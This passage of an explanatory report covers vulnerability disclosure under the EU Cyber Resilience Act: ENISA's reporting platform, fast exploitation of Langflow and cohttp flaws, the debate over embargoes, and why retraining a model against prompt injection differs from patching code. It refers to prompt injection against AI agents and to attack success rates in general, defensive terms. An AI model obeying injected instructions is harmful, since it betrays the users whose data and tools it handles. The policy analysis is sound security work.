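ENISA opened the platform on schedule and upgraded it on 4 November. The platform's public page doesn't show how many reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI vendor has reported a prompt injection. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform aren't due until September 2028.

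The preparations were rushed. The news site ComplexDiscovery found that, a week before the start, ENISA had marked almost every answer in its guidance as new or changed. The platform opened without a field for recording when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to prove they met the 24-hour deadline. ENISA provides no interface for submitting reports automatically.

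Some observers worry that attackers could target the reporting platform. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes it as a continuously updated register of dangerous flaws, many without a patch. The early warning limits this risk because it requires little technical detail. A CSIRT can also delay sharing a report with other countries on security grounds, for example while the parties are still coordinating disclosure.

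### Hours after an advisory, minutes after a fix

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents. A flaw disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server without a password. Exploiting this conventional vulnerability required no prompt injection.

The security firm Sysdig recorded the first attempts to exploit the flaw on its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, 20 to 21 hours after the advisory. Within 48 hours, attempts had come from six internet addresses. Four of the six sent identical requests within minutes of each other, so Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports that no public attack code existed and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description alone. The honeypot data shows how soon attacks began but not how many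 real servers were compromised.

The Act's deadlines would have done little to protect the first victims of such an attack. If a manufacturer had learned of the exploitation 21 hours after the advisory, its early warning would have been due by hour 45 and its fuller report by hour 93. Reports could still help people the attackers hadn't yet reached.

The interval was even shorter for cohttp, a library for building web services in OCaml. It had a path traversal flaw, which let outsiders request files they weren't supposed to reach. The timeline in OSV's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) lists a private report on 11 August, a public proposal for the fix on 14 August and a fixed release on 20 August. The maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy, quoted in Willison (2026), said his website began receiving probes for this kind of flaw "within about ten minutes" of the fix appearing.

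Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were monitoring public code. The timing supports this, but scanners routinely try path traversal on websites, so some of the probes could have been coincidental. The probes also don't show that any attack succeeded. The six days between the public fix and the release were risky either way, because anyone could study the flaw while most users had no fixed release to install.

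In *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, the maintainers urged users to upgrade as soon as possible and credited Sapphire Livingstone with finding the flaw and guiding the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the CVE entry to 29 August, nine days after the release. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the Linux distribution's cohttp packages as vulnerable after the maintainers released the fix.

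A fix to one program can also expose flaws in others. In June, *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted researchers who had found a flaw in widely used web servers. They warned that "any capable AI model" could turn the published fixes into a working exploit. They had used the same approach to find that Microsoft's IIS and two other servers were vulnerable.

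### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and AI has made independent discovery more likely.

Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote in March, in *Significant raise of reports*, that reports to the Linux kernel's security team had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He added that most were now correct, and that every day the team saw different people report the same bug. An attacker with similar tools could find the same bugs.

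In April, the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list that he was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with AI, because others could easily find them too. He also worried that AI services might train on confidential reports and reveal them to other users. He asked whether shorter embargoes would help.

A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find a flaw independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 2% each day. The probability that no attacker has found the flaw after t days is then 0.98^t, which is about 75% after 14 days, 40% after 45 days and 9% after 120 days. A project that can write a fix in a week gains little by waiting months to release it. But ending the embargo before a fix exists reveals the flaw to attackers while users have no patch.

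In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied to Stanley by arguing for keeping embargoes. The list already limited them to 14 days, which he considered much shorter than the time needed to train a new model on leaked reports. He also argued that others are less likely to soon find a flaw that takes tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to discover than one that a small model can find on a home computer. His main concern was that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. He argued that abandoning embargoes would turn more reports into emergencies, and that interrupted maintainers would finish fewer fixes.

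A third approach is to keep the fix private until the release is ready. In the cohttp case, this would have removed the six days in which the fix was public but the release wasn't. It would also help when a flaw is hard to find but obvious from its fix, since even a capable AI model finds a bug more easily when it knows where to look.

Fixing flaws in private also has drawbacks. Fewer people can review and test the change, and many open-source projects depend on outside volunteers for that work. Maintainers would also have to decide whom to trust. Juho Forsén, who has reported many security flaws in the Go programming language, has proposed that projects rely more on relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda thinks this would have been worthwhile with Forsén but doubts that the same would be true often enough.

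A private fix also becomes public at release, when attackers can compare the old and new code. If several products share the flaw, their makers need to release their fixes at the same time, as the web-server case illustrates, so coordinated embargoes remain useful but should be short. For a flaw in one open-source project, if a few trusted people can test the fix, preparing it privately and releasing it promptly seems the best compromise.

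### Repairing a service, a program and a model

The race between patching and exploitation depends on where the repair takes place.

| What the vendor repairs | Who must act | What the fix reveals | How customers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The vendor | Usually little, because the code stays private | They mostly have to trust the vendor |
| Installed program | The vendor, then every user | Often the flaw itself, especially in open-source code | By the version number |
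| Model | The vendor, then anyone running their own copy | Little about any single attack | Only by testing how often attacks succeed |

A vendor can repair a hosted service for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot. An installed program stays exposed until its user updates it, and a fix to a framework takes longer still to reach users because each application's developer must first adopt the new version. Automatic updates shorten the delay but make it more important to protect the release channel.

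A conventional patch changes a rule in the code, so the program can reject a particular dangerous request every time. Retraining a model on examples of injected instructions adjusts many numerical weights, which makes the model less likely to obey similar instructions. No single weight contains the flaw, and nobody can list all the wordings that will still work. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, calls this kind of vulnerability a "probabilistic tendency rather than a fixed flaw in a line of code".

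Claude Opus 5 was much safer than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser tests, but the attacks had not stopped working, so it would be misleading to call it the patched version. The improvement may not carry over to other attacks either, as the very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

The Act's 14-day deadline for a final report begins when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, so a vendor doesn't need to eliminate a model's susceptibility to prompt injection before completing the report. If the vendor retrains the model, the report would be most informative if it gave attack success rates before and after retraining, the number of attempts, and the type of attacker.

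Version numbers can also mislead when an installed program uses a hosted model. CMS warns that a model provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight, even if the manufacturer hasn't changed its own code. People who run a downloaded model have the opposite problem, because they keep the old weights until they replace them.

Retraining the model is usually too slow to be the first response to an attack. A vendor can more quickly disable the tool the attacker is using, restrict its permissions or block the route by which data leaves. Users don't have to install anything if those controls run on the vendor's servers, but if the controls are in an installed agent, the vendor still has to get the update to users before attackers reach them.
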